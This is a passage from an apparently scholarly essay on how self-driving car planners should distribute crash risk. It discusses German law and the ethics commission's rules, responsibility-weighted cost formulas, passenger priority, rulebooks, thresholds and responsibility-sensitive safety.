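This is an ex ante argument, like Frick's about the risky vaccine. The philosophers Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin had made a closely related one in an article that the commission cites. They argued that a rule to minimise the number of victims lowers each person's risk in advance, so everyone has a reason to accept it. On their view, the rule doesn't offset one person's life against the lives of others, because it serves each person's interests. Nida-Rümelin also spoke to the commission about dilemmas when it consulted outside experts in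 January 2017.

The commission accepted much of this reasoning but refused to conclude that a vehicle may sacrifice one person in an emergency to save several. It called any killing or serious injury by a self-driving vehicle wrong "without exception", and added that nobody has a duty to die for others, even if that is the only way to save them.

These two positions are hard to reconcile. The commission compared the programs to airbags. If an airbag inflates improperly and kills someone, the death is a wrong, but the manufacturer isn't liable if it did everything it reasonably could to make the airbag safe. A program could likewise be permissible even though every death it causes is a wrong. However, that airbag has malfunctioned, whereas a car that steers into one person to spare five is working as designed.

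The two positions would be consistent if "programming to reduce injuries" meant only measures such as braking earlier and leaving people more room, and never redirecting danger towards someone who was safe. This seems the most defensible reading of rule 9, but it is narrower than what the commission wrote, since the commission's examples include minimising the number of people injured or killed.

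### What if everyone benefits, but unequally?

The argument also depends on the words "in equal measure". Suppose a new camera recognises pedestrians better than cyclists, reducing pedestrians' risk by 40% and cyclists' risk by 20%. It fails the condition because the reductions are unequal, but rejecting it would leave both groups in more danger, which is the levelling-down problem again.

It also isn't clear what an equal measure is when people start from different risks. If cyclists have a risk of 60 in a million and car passengers 20, an equal reduction could mean taking 10 off each, which leaves them at 50 and 10, or cutting each by 25%, which leaves them at 45 and 15.

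The commission's own reasoning supports a weaker condition. A program is in everyone's interest if it lowers everyone's risk, by whatever amount. This condition would allow the camera, but as with Hansson's criterion, the result depends on what we compare the program with.

This example uses invented figures. In some emergencies, a car must hit either a person walking alone or a group of five, and whoever it hits dies. Some people always walk alone and others always walk in groups. Each person has a 100 in a million chance per year of being in such an emergency, and human drivers hit each side equally often. Self-driving cars prevent nine out of ten of these emergencies. In the rest, they either pick a side at random or always spare the group.

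| Driver | Yearly risk to a person who walks alone, per million | Yearly risk to a person who walks in a group, per million |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 50 | 50 |
| Self-driving, picks at random | 5 | 5 |
| Self-driving, spares the group | 10 | 0 |

The car that spares the group makes everyone much safer than human drivers do, though not equally. It kills one person per emergency, while the random car kills three on average, but people who walk alone face twice the risk they would from the random car. They could welcome self-driving cars and still object to the rule about groups, which doesn't benefit them. They are like the children in Frick's example whose genotype stops the vaccine from working.

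Taken literally, the equal-measure condition allows the random car but forbids the one that spares the group, so it rules out the programming the commission wanted to justify. The weaker condition allows both cars if the alternative is a human driver, but it forbids the car that spares the group if the alternative is the random car.

The commission's argument is much stronger if people are sometimes alone and sometimes in the group. If everybody were the lone walker in one emergency out of six, sparing the group would reduce each person's yearly risk from 5 in a million to about 1.7. Anyone who is alone in fewer than half of these emergencies still benefits. The argument therefore depends partly on how people travel, and it is weakest for those who nearly always walk or cycle alone. A car can't easily exempt them the way a doctor can exempt a patient with a known allergy from a vaccine.

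### People who are already in danger

The commission reached no consensus about cases in which several people are already in imminent danger and all that matters is saving as many innocent people as possible. It wrote that choosing the action that would kill the fewest people would "appear reasonable", but it recommended further research.

For example, a car that can steer but not stop might skid towards a crossing with three people on one side and one on the other. Saving the three seems right to many people. But the court forbade shooting down a hijacked aircraft, even though its passengers are also in imminent danger and shooting it down might result in the fewest deaths. A defender of the exception could reply that soldiers would be attacking the passengers, while the car, like Foot's tram driver, will hit somebody whatever it does.

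This exception is also hard to implement in a motion planner, which has no category of people who are "already in danger". The planner might calculate a 90% chance of hitting one person, a 20% chance of hitting someone at the kerb and a 1% chance of hitting someone in a doorway. The commission didn't say how likely a collision must be before a person counts as already in danger. Although rule 5 is about risk, this part of the commission's report treats people as either in danger or safe, as trolley cases do.

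### What the Road Traffic Act adopted

In 2021 the government proposed a law for vehicles that drive without a human driver in approved areas. According to the memorandum accompanying the bill, the Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), the accident-avoidance provision was meant to reflect the commission's main findings. Parliament passed the bill on 20 May 2021 with many changes, which appear in the Bundesrat's *Gesetz zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), but left the three requirements for accident avoidance unchanged.

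These requirements are in section 1e(2), number 2, of the Road Traffic Act. In translation, a vehicle must have an accident-avoidance system that:

- (a) is "designed to prevent and reduce damage";
- (b) considers the importance of the legal interests at stake if it can't avoid damaging one or another of them, "the protection of human life having the highest priority"; and
- (c) provides for "no further weighting by personal characteristics" if it can't avoid endangering one human life or another.

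Part (b) refers to damage (*Schädigung*), but part (c) refers to danger (*Gefährdung*). The change of word suggests that part (c) applies when a vehicle can only choose whose life to put at risk, even if nobody is certain to die. If so, a planner that gave an old person's risk less weight than a young person's would break the law whether or not a crash followed.

Part (c) doesn't forbid counting people, since the number of people in a group isn't a personal characteristic of any of them. The provision omits the ban on offsetting victims, which the commission put in the same rule as the ban on personal features. It also doesn't require saving the greater number.

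The government argued in its memorandum that a list of individual dilemmas would always have gaps, so the law should only set a general framework for programming. It added that any legal rule on dilemmas must respect human dignity and the right to life. The constitutional argument against offsetting therefore still applies, and parliament didn't settle the question the commission had failed to agree on.

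The Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr later added more detailed requirements in an ordinance, the *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022). Under one of these, if a vehicle can avoid endangering its occupants' lives only by endangering the lives of people outside, it may not give those people's protection a lower priority than that of its occupants.

| The commission's rule | Counterpart in the 2021 Act or the 2022 ordinance |
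|---|---|
| 2: less harm than human drivers | Part (a), but without a comparison to human drivers |
| 5: prevent dilemmas from arising | Approved operating areas and safe stopping |
| 7: people before animals and property | Part (b), which mentions only human life by name |
| 8: no standard answer to genuine dilemmas | No rules for individual dilemmas |
| 9: no distinction by personal features | Part (c) |
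| 9: no offsetting of victims | Not in the provision |
| 9: reducing injuries may be justifiable | Part (a), but nothing on numbers of people |
| 9: don't sacrifice non-involved people | Only the ordinance's rule about people outside the vehicle |

Rule 5 may have the most practical effect, although the accident-avoidance provision doesn't mention it. A vehicle may drive itself only in an area that the authorities have approved. According to the memorandum, this requirement could exclude places with ungated level crossings or adjoining farm and forest tracks if the vehicle can't follow the traffic rules there. When the vehicle reaches the limits of its system, it must enter a "minimal-risk condition", which means stopping in the safest possible place with its hazard lights on. A human supervisor outside the vehicle can suggest a manoeuvre, but the vehicle must not carry it out if doing so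 would endanger anyone.

The accident-avoidance provision covers only some automated cars. Section 1a of the Act (in Haufe's *§§ 1*) regulates cars that can drive themselves for a while but need a driver ready to take over. Their systems must obey traffic law and warn the driver in good time, but the section has no equivalent of parts (a) to (c).

### The European recommendations and later changes

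The European Commission's expert group published 20 recommendations in 2020. They aren't binding, and they cover much more than crashes, including privacy, discrimination, the explanation of automated decisions and compensation for victims. The group approached dilemmas differently from the German commission, accepting that it may be impossible to regulate exactly what a vehicle does in an unavoidable crash. It thought the vehicle's behaviour could still be ethical if it resulted from how the vehicle distributes risk all the time, provided that this distribution makes roads safer and treats categories of road users more equally.

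This approach avoids the question of who is already in danger, because the vehicle applies the same principles before and during an emergency, but it doesn't solve the problem of unequal benefits. In the example of the lone walkers, everyone at risk is a pedestrian. If five people walk in groups for every one who walks alone, sparing the group cuts the average pedestrian's risk from 5 in a million to about 1.7 in a million. An inspector who compared only pedestrians, cyclists and car occupants would record an improvement and miss the doubled risk to people who walk alone.

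More recent legal changes have mostly been about getting vehicles onto the road. *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), a paper by the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages), describes the law as of May 2026. An ordinance of July 2025 allows a person to control a vehicle remotely. A government bill of January 2026 would replace the term "highly or fully automated driving" with "automated driving". Neither change concerns how a vehicle should distribute harm.

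The European Union can approve a type of vehicle for sale in all member states, but it has so far approved vehicles that need no driver under set conditions only in small series of up to 1,500. According to studies and companies cited by the research service, the main obstacle to selling such vehicles widely is the lack of common international rules. Mercedes-Benz and BMW had German approval for systems that still need a driver ready to take over, but in early 2026 both announced that they would stop offering them, citing high costs and low demand.

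## Should passengers, or those who create a danger, bear more of the risk?

The total-risk, equality and maximin principles treat a risk the same way whoever bears it and whatever caused it. Some people think a car should give its own passengers more protection than these principles would. Others think passengers should get less, because they chose to travel in a heavy machine. Another view is that anyone who causes a danger by reckless behaviour has a weaker claim to be protected from it.

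### Passengers first

In October 2016 the magazine *Car and Driver* quoted Christoph von Hugo, a safety manager at Mercedes-Benz, as saying that the company's self-driving cars would save the people inside them, reportedly because a car can be surest of saving its own occupants. Daimler, the parent company, then said that the magazine had misquoted him, and that neither programmers nor automated systems are entitled to weigh the value of human lives.

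The reported reason doesn't justify giving passengers extra weight. If one manoeuvre has a 90% chance of saving the passenger and another has a 60% chance of saving a pedestrian, the total-risk principle already favours the passenger. Extra weight changes the result only when the pedestrian has more to gain.

A better argument starts from the relationship between passengers and their car. Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2020), in *Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, suggest that a passenger may see the car as acting on her behalf, and so expect it to favour her and her family. They think some partiality of this kind can be morally admirable, as long as her interests aren't the only thing that counts.

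Even a modest priority for passengers can matter in ordinary driving. In the earlier example of the cyclist and the truck, a car that gives both people's risks equal weight moves away from the cyclist. If it gives the passenger's risk more than about 1.7 times the weight of the cyclist's, it stays close to the cyclist, and about eight more people die over ten million passes.

Manufacturers also have a commercial reason to put passengers first. *Autonomous Vehicles Business Ethics and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic* (2020) expresses doubt that firms would comply with ethical limits that reduce their profits, because they normally design products to satisfy consumers.

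### People who create the danger

Kauppinen (2020), in *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?*, argues for nearly the opposite of passenger priority. He starts from the ethics of self-defence, particularly Jeff McMahan's account of who is liable to harm. On this account, someone is liable to a harm if she has lost her right not to suffer it through something she did. She needn't deserve the harm, or even be to blame.

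Kauppinen extends this idea to accidents. In his first case, three students are racing each other home from a party when they jump over a wall in front of a truck. The driver can't stop in time and can avoid them only by steering onto the footpath, where a man called Sven is walking back to work after lunch. Kauppinen thinks she shouldn't steer towards Sven, even though three lives are at risk on the road and only one on the path. His reason is that the students took a risk, and Sven shouldn't have to bear the consequences.

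In the second case, three marathon runners take a wrong turn because of misleading signs. They have good reason to believe the road is closed to traffic, and they too appear suddenly in front of a vehicle. Like the students, they caused the danger, but they couldn't have known they would. Kauppinen thinks they keep their full right to protection, so this driver should steer towards the single pedestrian.

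He proposes that someone is responsible for a dangerous situation if three conditions hold:

- She was in a position to know that her action had a non-negligible risk of creating such a situation.
- She could have done something else without an unreasonable cost to herself or others.
- She acted voluntarily.

Anyone who can redirect the danger should normally direct it towards people who meet these conditions, ideally in proportion to how responsible they are. This duty takes precedence over reducing total harm. Kauppinen defends it on contractualist grounds, arguing that people who could easily have avoided creating a danger have a weaker objection to bearing it than people who had no such choice.

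### Is the passenger responsible too?

Kauppinen applies the same conditions to someone who uses a self-driving car. Jerry maintains his car well, but in freak circumstances it goes out of control and heads for Janey, who is sunbathing in a park. The car can hit her or crash into a ravine with Jerry inside. Jerry has done nothing blameworthy, but he chose to travel in a heavy machine that he knew might endanger people, while Janey's sunbathing had only a negligible chance of forcing a choice about whom to harm. Kauppinen concludes that Jerry is slightly liable and Janey isn't.

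A human driver in Jerry's position might be allowed to save her own life by not steering away from Janey, because morality may not demand that people sacrifice themselves. The programmer's own life isn't at stake, so she can't use this excuse and should make the car favour Janey by default. Because Jerry's liability is low, Kauppinen suggests the car could choose at random, with perhaps a four-in-five chance of endangering Jerry and a one-in-five chance of endangering Janey. Over a hundred such accidents, about 80 users and 20 bystanders would bear the danger.

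Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin deny that users are responsible in this way, because a user whose car crashes did nothing different from users whose cars didn't. Kauppinen replies that Jerry's bad luck frees him from blame but not from liability, which depends on who made the choice that put somebody in danger.

That seems a fair reply about Jerry, but it doesn't cover every passenger. A child in the back seat didn't choose the trip. Someone taking a heart attack patient to hospital may have no reasonable alternative, and Kauppinen accepts that such a driver is fully excused. So his argument supports favouring bystanders over people who freely chose to travel by car, and a car may not be able to tell which passengers did. The argument also gets weaker as cars get safer, because the risk a user knowingly creates gets closer to the negligible risk Janey creates by sunbathing.

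Geisslinger and colleagues give a simpler reason for asking people in vehicles to bear more risk, one that doesn't depend on anyone's choices. They refer to strict liability, the legal principle that people who carry on a dangerous activity are liable for the damage it causes even if they aren't at fault. Cars and trucks have far more mass and speed than pedestrians and cyclists, and there would be hardly any traffic deaths without them. People in motor vehicles should therefore accept a little more risk to protect others. Sensors can usually distinguish a truck from a bicycle, so engineers can program this rule. But a bus is heavier than a car and yet adds less danger per passenger, and it would be odd to penalise people for taking the bus.

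### Claims, ranks and thresholds

Evans and colleagues' ethical valence theory can give priority either to passengers or to people outside the car. Every road user has a claim not to be harmed, and the claim is stronger when the injury would be worse. Each also has a valence, a rank that reflects how acceptable the public would find it to protect that person. A "moral profile" then determines how the car balances its passengers against everyone else. The theory applies only in dilemmas, and other software handles normal driving.

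They describe two profiles. Under risk-averse altruism, the car protects the person with the highest rank unless this would put its passengers at severe risk. Under threshold egoism, it protects its passengers unless this would put a higher-ranked person at severe risk. A risk counts as severe if the collision would change a pedestrian's speed by more than about 25 km/h, or a car occupant's speed by more than about 28 km/h in a frontal crash.

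In their worked example, a car must hit another car, a pedestrian or a wall. The pedestrian has the highest rank. The choice depends on the car's speed beforehand:

| Profile | At 54 km/h | At 27 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-averse altruism | Hits the pedestrian | Hits the wall |
| Threshold egoism | Hits the wall | Hits the pedestrian |

At 27 km/h, neither hitting the wall nor hitting the pedestrian is severe, so each profile protects the people it favours. At 54 km/h, both collisions are severe and the results reverse, so the "altruistic" car hits the pedestrian at the speed more likely to kill him.

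The sharp threshold causes this. The altruistic car hits the wall if that impact would be just under 28 km/h, but if it would be just over, the car hits the pedestrian instead, at a speed already above the limit for severe injury to someone on foot. The passengers' danger has barely changed, but the pedestrian now bears all of the impact. A planner that compares risks could account for this small change without ignoring the pedestrian's much greater danger.

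The ranking in the example is also a problem in Germany because it places young pedestrians above old ones. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the German commission forbids distinctions by age, and suggest that ranking types of road user by vulnerability might comply. Their sequel, *Automated Driving Without Ethics* (Evans, de Moura and colleagues, 2023), applies the theory to several decision rules. It is meant to accommodate different moral positions and test how acceptable the public finds them, so it doesn't determine whether passengers should come first.

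### Who is "not involved"?

The last sentence of the German commission's rule 9 forbids people involved in creating the risks of mobility from sacrificing people who aren't. This seems to protect Janey from Jerry. Whether it protects other people depends on what "involved" means, which can be read in at least three ways. The table shows whom each reading would treat as not involved.

| Person | Not involved = outside the self-driving car | Not involved = not using a motor vehicle | Not involved = didn't cause this danger |
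|---|---|---|---|
| Sunbather in a park | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Careful driver of another car | Yes | No | Yes |
| Student who jumps over the wall | Yes | Yes | No |

The commission wrote about the risks of mobility in general, not about who caused a particular accident. This supports the second reading, but that reading leaves the position of cyclists unclear, since they also travel and can injure pedestrians. The third reading is closest to Kauppinen's view, though he would add that the marathon runners caused the danger without being responsible for it.

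Giving passengers absolute priority breaks the rule on every reading, because it would let the car hit the sunbather to save them. Risk-averse altruism also breaks the rule if the pedestrian in the example is merely walking past. Favouring people outside heavy vehicles fits the second reading well. The lottery Kauppinen suggests is harder to reconcile with the rule, because one time in five the car would hit Janey to save Jerry.

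Someone could defend the lottery by arguing that letting an out-of-control car continue doesn't "sacrifice" anyone, whereas steering into her would. This distinction between doing and allowing harm is hard to apply to a machine that engineers programmed in advance. Justice Everywhere's *What, if any, harm can a self-driving car do?* supports a constraint against self-driving cars doing harm, but doesn't settle what form it should take. The word "sacrifice" also makes rule 9 a poor guide to ordinary driving. A car that passes slightly closer to a cyclist to protect its passenger shifts some risk onto the cyclist, but few people would say it sacrifices him.

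### Turning responsibility into a number

Geisslinger and colleagues added a responsibility principle to their 2022 planner. Each road user i gets a factor rᵢ of at least 0 and less than 1, which reduces the weight of that person's risk. If the factor is 0, the risk counts in full. They exclude 1 because it would give the person's risk no weight in this part of the formula.

Three things can raise the factor:

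- **Breaking traffic rules.** Running a red light should count for more than forgetting to indicate.
- **The mass of a vehicle.** Motor vehicles get a small factor however well they behave.
- **Room for manoeuvre.** In a rear-end collision, the vehicle behind usually has more opportunity to prevent the crash, so it bears more responsibility.

The planner uses reachable sets to check for rule-breaking. A reachable set is the area that a road user could physically and legally reach by a given moment, and it grows as the planner looks further ahead. If a cyclist has a red light, for example, her set ends at the stop line, even though she could physically ride on. The planner treats her as responsible for a possible collision in the middle of the junction, because that point lies outside her set, but not for one that might happen while she waits behind the line.

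The formula, in the notation used earlier, is

J(u) = a × T(u)/N + b × E(u) + c × M(u) − a × Σ rᵢ(u) × Rᵢ(u)

Here N is the number of road users, and E and M now stand for the 2022 versions of the equality and maximin terms. The last term subtracts part of each responsible person's risk. But the formula divides the total risk by N and doesn't divide the last term. Together, these two terms give person i's risk a weight of

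a × (1/N − rᵢ)

With four road users and a factor of 0.5, the weight is a × (0.25 − 0.5) = −0.25a. Because the weight is negative, the car can lower its cost by putting that person in more danger. But Geisslinger and colleagues say the planner should never try to increase a responsible person's risk without any benefit.

Geisslinger corrects this in his 2024 thesis by dividing the responsibility term by N as well. The weight becomes a × (1 − rᵢ)/N, which is 0.125a in the same example and can never be negative. He warns that a negative weight would amount to punishing the responsible person. The mistake is in the 2022 formula as printed, and the principle works without it. The software, which is public as TUMFTM's *EthicalTrajectoryPlanning*, may calculate the term differently from the printed formula. Geisslinger and colleagues left the responsibility principle out of their simulation tests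 because the simulated road users didn't react to the car.

### Would the corrected formula spare Sven?

Even the corrected formula can give a different answer from Kauppinen's. Suppose the truck in his first case drives itself and carries one passenger, who is safe either way. Anyone it hits bears a risk of 0.5, and everyone else's risk is 0. The worst possible harm is the same in both directions, so the maximin term doesn't affect the choice. Each of the three students has a responsibility factor r.

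| | Hit the three students | Hit Sven |
|---|---|---|
| Average risk | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Average difference in risk | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Reduction for responsibility | 0.3r | 0 |
| Cost if a = b = 1 | 0.6 − 0.3r | 0.3 |

With equal weights, the truck would avoid Sven only if r were more than 1, which isn't allowed. It therefore hits him however reckless the students were, because the responsibility factor reduces the students' risk only in the total-risk term, while the equality term still includes it in full.

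If engineers removed the equality term, the truck would spare Sven when r is above two thirds. With ten students instead of three, r would have to be above 0.9. Kauppinen doesn't mean for the duty to protect Sven to disappear so easily as the group grows, although he allows that preventing a catastrophe could override it. A weighted sum makes responsibility one consideration among several, whereas he thinks it should normally decide the matter before anyone counts lives.

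### A child and a man running for his life

A reachable set can show that someone has broken a rule, but not why. Suppose a six-year-old runs into the road after a ball. The possible collision lies outside the area she could lawfully reach, so the planner can assign her the same factor as an adult who steps out while looking at his phone. But she may not understand the danger, and if she doesn't, she doesn't meet Kauppinen's first condition.

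Misjudging a child's responsibility can change what the car does. Suppose the car can brake hard, which exposes its passenger to a risk of 0.003 from the truck behind, or brake more gently, which exposes the child to a risk of 0.004. If all other risks are negligible, the total-risk principle favours braking hard. But if the planner wrongly applies a responsibility factor of 0.5 to the child, her weighted risk falls to 0.002. On the total-risk and responsibility terms alone, the car then brakes gently and puts her in more danger.

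Engineers could exempt children from bearing more of the risk when they create a danger, if the sensors can recognise them. But this exemption may break Germany's ban on weighting people by personal characteristics. If the planner ignores age, it treats a child like an adult.

An adult can also have a good reason to run into the road. Kauppinen says that if his three students had been fleeing a terrorist attack, they wouldn't be responsible, because staying put would have been too dangerous. Geisslinger and colleagues discuss almost the same case, a pedestrian running for his life, and accept that their planner can't be expected to have all the information needed to recognise it.

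Kauppinen wrote in 2020 that people are fairly good at judging from subtle cues whether someone is being reckless, but that automated vehicles could not do this and would not be able to in the near future. He considered a compromise in which human drivers take over where there are many pedestrians, which he expected to cause more accidents overall but save some innocent people. It would also bring back the problem of distracted people needing time to regain awareness of the traffic.

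A more cautious rule would keep the factor for vehicle mass, which sensors can estimate, and set it to zero for people on foot unless the car has strong evidence that they are to blame. Geisslinger and colleagues might object that this gives up a deterrent, since they hope the principle will discourage pedestrians who know the car will stop from stepping out in front of it. But a factor can only deter people who know about it, and the child chasing her ball doesn't know about it.

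## What forms can an ethical rule take in a motion planner?

A responsibility factor is a weight, which is only one of the forms a moral rule can take in software. Engineers can also turn the rule into a constraint, give it a fixed place in an order of priorities, set a threshold and specify what happens beyond it, or keep certain facts out of the model. If two companies program the same sentence of the German Road Traffic Act in different forms, their cars might do opposite things in the same situation.

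### Costs and constraints

Costs and constraints come from optimal control, a branch of engineering. Gerdes and Thornton (2016), in *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that they resemble two traditions in ethics. A planner that minimises a cost function works like a consequentialist, who judges actions by their results. A constraint is more like a duty in deontological ethics, which holds that some acts are wrong even when they lead to good results.

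Their simplest cost function keeps a car on its path without jerking the wheel:

J = C₁ × Σ e² + C₂ × Σ |Δδ|

Here e is the car's distance from its intended path at each moment, Δδ is the change in steering angle from one moment to the next, and C₁ and C₂ are weights. If engineers raise C₂, the car steers more gently but strays further from the path. That trade-off wrongs nobody, but if they added a term for hitting a pedestrian, the formula would treat some amount of smooth steering as worth a collision. They could give the new term an enormous weight, but when some weights are vastly larger than others, the calculation can become unstable and produce extreme steering commands. Gerdes and Thornton therefore make avoiding collisions a constraint, so the car takes a safe path whenever one exists, however sharply it has to steer.

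When every option breaks a constraint, the constraint gives no guidance, and engineers call the problem infeasible. A simple solver then returns no solution, even though the car is still moving. The usual remedy is a soft constraint, which works like an ordinary constraint when the car can satisfy it and otherwise becomes a very high penalty.

Gerdes and Thornton suggest three of these, modelled on Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. The car should avoid hitting pedestrians and cyclists above all, then other vehicles, then any other object. To apply this ranking, the car only has to classify what is in front of it, without estimating injuries, which is an advantage because it can detect little from its sensors about the people in a crash. But the ranking ignores severity. Taken strictly, it would make a car crash head-on into another car at 80 km/h rather than brush a cyclist's handlebar at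 walking pace. Gerdes and Thornton accept that their rules won't always produce the best outcome, and think society might tolerate this in return for clarity.

### When may a car break a traffic rule?

Gerdes and Thornton argue that human drivers treat many traffic laws as costs, even though these laws seem like natural constraints. Drivers roll through stop signs, go slightly over the speed limit and cross a double yellow line to get past a double-parked van. Google's self-driving cars at first had trouble at four-way stops because they waited for everybody else to stop completely. Google programmed its cars to exceed the posted limit when this was safer.

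Gerdes and Thornton simulated a car on a two-lane road with an obstacle blocking its lane. What the car did depended on how they had coded the lane boundaries:

- With hard constraints on both sides, it stopped and stayed there, which made the obstacle longer for everyone behind.
- With a low cost for crossing the centre line, as in a passing zone, it overtook on the left if nobody was coming.
- With a high cost for the centre line, because the view ahead was poor, it could use the shoulder instead.

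Avoiding other vehicles remained a constraint throughout. This division seems sensible, but the constraint protects only road users the car has detected, so the penalty for crossing the line has to rise where the car can't see far.

Breaking a rule is harder to justify when it puts somebody else at risk. Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*, simulated a car behind a cyclist riding at 5 km/h on a road where overtaking is illegal. They scored four trajectories from the points of view of a policymaker, who cares about lane rules, a driver, who wants to save time, and the cyclist, who wants enough room and dislikes having a car close behind for long. With the three views weighted equally, overtaking with the smallest gap scored best and staying behind the cyclist scored worst. This weighting counted the cyclist's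 safety and comfort no more than the driver's time.

To keep designers from ignoring anyone, Suryana and colleagues also multiply each score by a balance term, which is highest when the weights are equal and falls to zero if one party has no weight. Whoever sets the weights can use the term to spot an imbalance. But the term depends only on the weights, so it multiplies all four scores by the same number and can't change their order or give the cyclist a wider gap.

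### Strict priorities

With a strict order of priorities, no gain in a less important good can make up for a loss in a more important one. Mathematicians call such an order lexicographic because it works like a dictionary, where the second letter of a word matters only if the first letters are the same. The planner compares all trajectories on the most important rule, keeps the best ones, compares those on the next rule, and so on. Hong Wang and colleagues proposed a planner based on lexicographic optimisation in 2020.

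Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, describe a related method from the self-driving car company nuTonomy. Each rule is a formula that measures how badly a trajectory breaks it. For a speed limit of 45 km/h, for example, the formula can multiply the time the car spends above the limit by the excess speed. A rule against hurting people can measure the kinetic energy that a crash transfers to human bodies, which would avoid the absurd choice between the handlebar and the head-on crash. A rulebook is a set of these rules with priorities among them. Because every trajectory gets scores, no situation is infeasible for the planner, and it selects the least terrible option if all of them are terrible.

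Engineers can still use weights in a rulebook by giving several rules the same rank and combining them in a weighted sum. Strict priority then holds only between groups of rules. nuTonomy's software had about 15 rules. Censi and colleagues estimated that full coverage of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including one against scaring farm animals, arranged in about a dozen ranked groups.

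In one experiment, researchers gave a car's planner false data showing two vehicles suddenly appearing 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, and moving slowly towards the car. The car was travelling at 9.5 m/s and couldn't stop in time. When the rulebook treated all collisions alike, the planner swerved into the opposite lane, where the car had more distance to brake and would hit the other vehicle at a lower speed. When the rulebook gave priority to avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault, the planner kept the car in its lane, and it hit the vehicle that was driving the wrong way.

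A car following this kind of rulebook would presumably spare Sven, the pedestrian in Kauppinen's example, no matter how many reckless students were in the road, which the Munich formula couldn't guarantee. But legal fault and moral responsibility can differ, and a company has a financial interest in ranking collisions by who would have to pay for them.

Ordinary weighted sums can't fully reproduce a strict order, as Penlington, Zanardi and Frazzoli (2024), in *Optimization of Rulebooks via Asymptotically Representing Lexicographic Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles*, explain. For two rules, they use the formula

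f = λ² × r₀ + λ × r₁

where r₀ measures how badly a trajectory breaks the more important rule and r₁ how badly it breaks the other. If λ is 10, one unit of r₀ counts as much as ten units of r₁, and if λ is 1,000, it counts as much as a thousand. For any two trajectories that differ on the more important rule, a large enough λ gives the right answer. But the difference between them can be as small as you like, so no single λ is right for every pair. Penlington and colleagues therefore increase λ while the planner is searching. The alternative is to solve a separate problem for each rule in turn, which they consider too complex to be practical.

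### What happens to very small risks

Suppose a car must either endanger a person or destroy property worth €30,000. Engineers have assigned 1 point to each €1,000 of expected damage and 100 points to each unit of risk to a person. The possible injury has a harm of 0.2 out of a maximum of 1. The last column of the table uses a strict priority that ignores any risk below one in ten million.

| The car's options | Weighted cost | Strict priority | Strict priority above a threshold |
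|---|---|---|---|
| Certain injury, or €30,000 of damage | 20 points against 30: injures the person | Destroys the property | Destroys the property |
| One-in-a-billion chance of the injury, or €30,000 of damage | 0.00000002 points against 30: accepts the risk | Destroys the property | Accepts the risk |

The weighted cost lets enough property damage outweigh an injury. Goodall objects to strict rankings, such as the strict priority, because they let a negligible risk to a person override everything else.

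A much larger weight would also give sensible answers in both rows. At a million points per unit of risk, the certain injury would outweigh property worth up to €200 million, while the one-in-a-billion chance would count for 20 cents. But if the same weight applied to delay, at roughly the value of time that Goodall cited, a passenger would have to wait about three days to spare someone a one-in-a-million risk of death. Engineers would have to trade risk against delay at a different rate than against property, and explain why.

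The threshold also lets the planner ignore a risk just below it, even if a fleet imposes that risk so often that people die.

Engineers must also apply the threshold to each risk rather than to the difference between two risks. Suppose a planner treats risks as equal when they differ by less than 10 in 100 million. Trajectories A, B and C carry risks of 0, 6 and 12 in 100 million and cause €3,000, €2,000 and €1,000 of damage. The planner ranks B above A and C above B because each causes less damage, but it ranks A above C because A is safer, so it has no best trajectory.

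### A threshold with a fallback

A threshold becomes more useful when engineers specify what the car must do after crossing it. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) does this with responsibility-sensitive safety, a model developed at the company Mobileye. The model is based on the duty of care, the legal requirement to take reasonable care when one's actions could harm others. It covers following distance, cutting in, right of way and limited visibility, and it requires a car to avoid an accident whenever it can do so without causing another.

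For a car that follows another, the minimum safe distance is

d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)² / 2b − v_f² / 2B

or zero if the result is negative. Here vᵣ and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the rear car's response time, and a is the most it might accelerate during that time. After that it brakes at a rate of at least b, and B is the hardest braking it expects from the car in front. If the gap falls below d, the rear car must brake in this way until the gap is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved that a car that does so will never hit the one in front, provided that the front car doesn't reverse or brake harder than B.

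Choosing B requires a judgment about probabilities, although the formula contains none. Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s, with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s² and b = 4 m/s². If the rear car allows for the front car braking at up to 8 m/s², it has to keep 40 metres away. If it allows for only 6 m/s², 32 metres is enough, but it may crash whenever the front car brakes harder. To be ready for a car that stops instantly, it would need 65 metres, and traffic would hardly flow. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these values, which would in effect mean deciding how rare a danger must be before a car may ignore it.

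*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) interprets the model as an obligation to avoid aggressive driving and a permission to drive assertively. A cost function cannot naturally express a permission, because it treats every option above the minimum cost as a mistake. With a threshold, cars that keep 45 and 60 metres away both comply. A later Munich planner also treats maximum acceptable risk as a threshold, and uses trajectories above it only when none lies below.

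Responsibility-sensitive safety gives less help when a crash is unavoidable. It requires an evasive manoeuvre only if that would prevent the collision without breaching the car's duties to everyone else. If another driver's mistake means the car must hit either a truck or a cyclist, the model doesn't rank the two.

### Leaving a fact out

Engineers can sometimes build a moral rule into a planner by withholding a fact from it. If the formula for harm has no term for age, the planner can't use age to give an old person's risk less weight than a young person's. An inspector can easily confirm that the term is missing by reading the code.

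The omission doesn't guarantee equal treatment, however. Hölzer describes three ways a car can unintentionally treat groups unequally. Sensors detect small objects less well, which puts children at a disadvantage. Training data may contain too few people from some groups. And developers who measure only average performance may not notice that the car recognises people with one skin tone less reliably than others. To find such gaps, developers need test data labelled with the characteristics that the planner must ignore.

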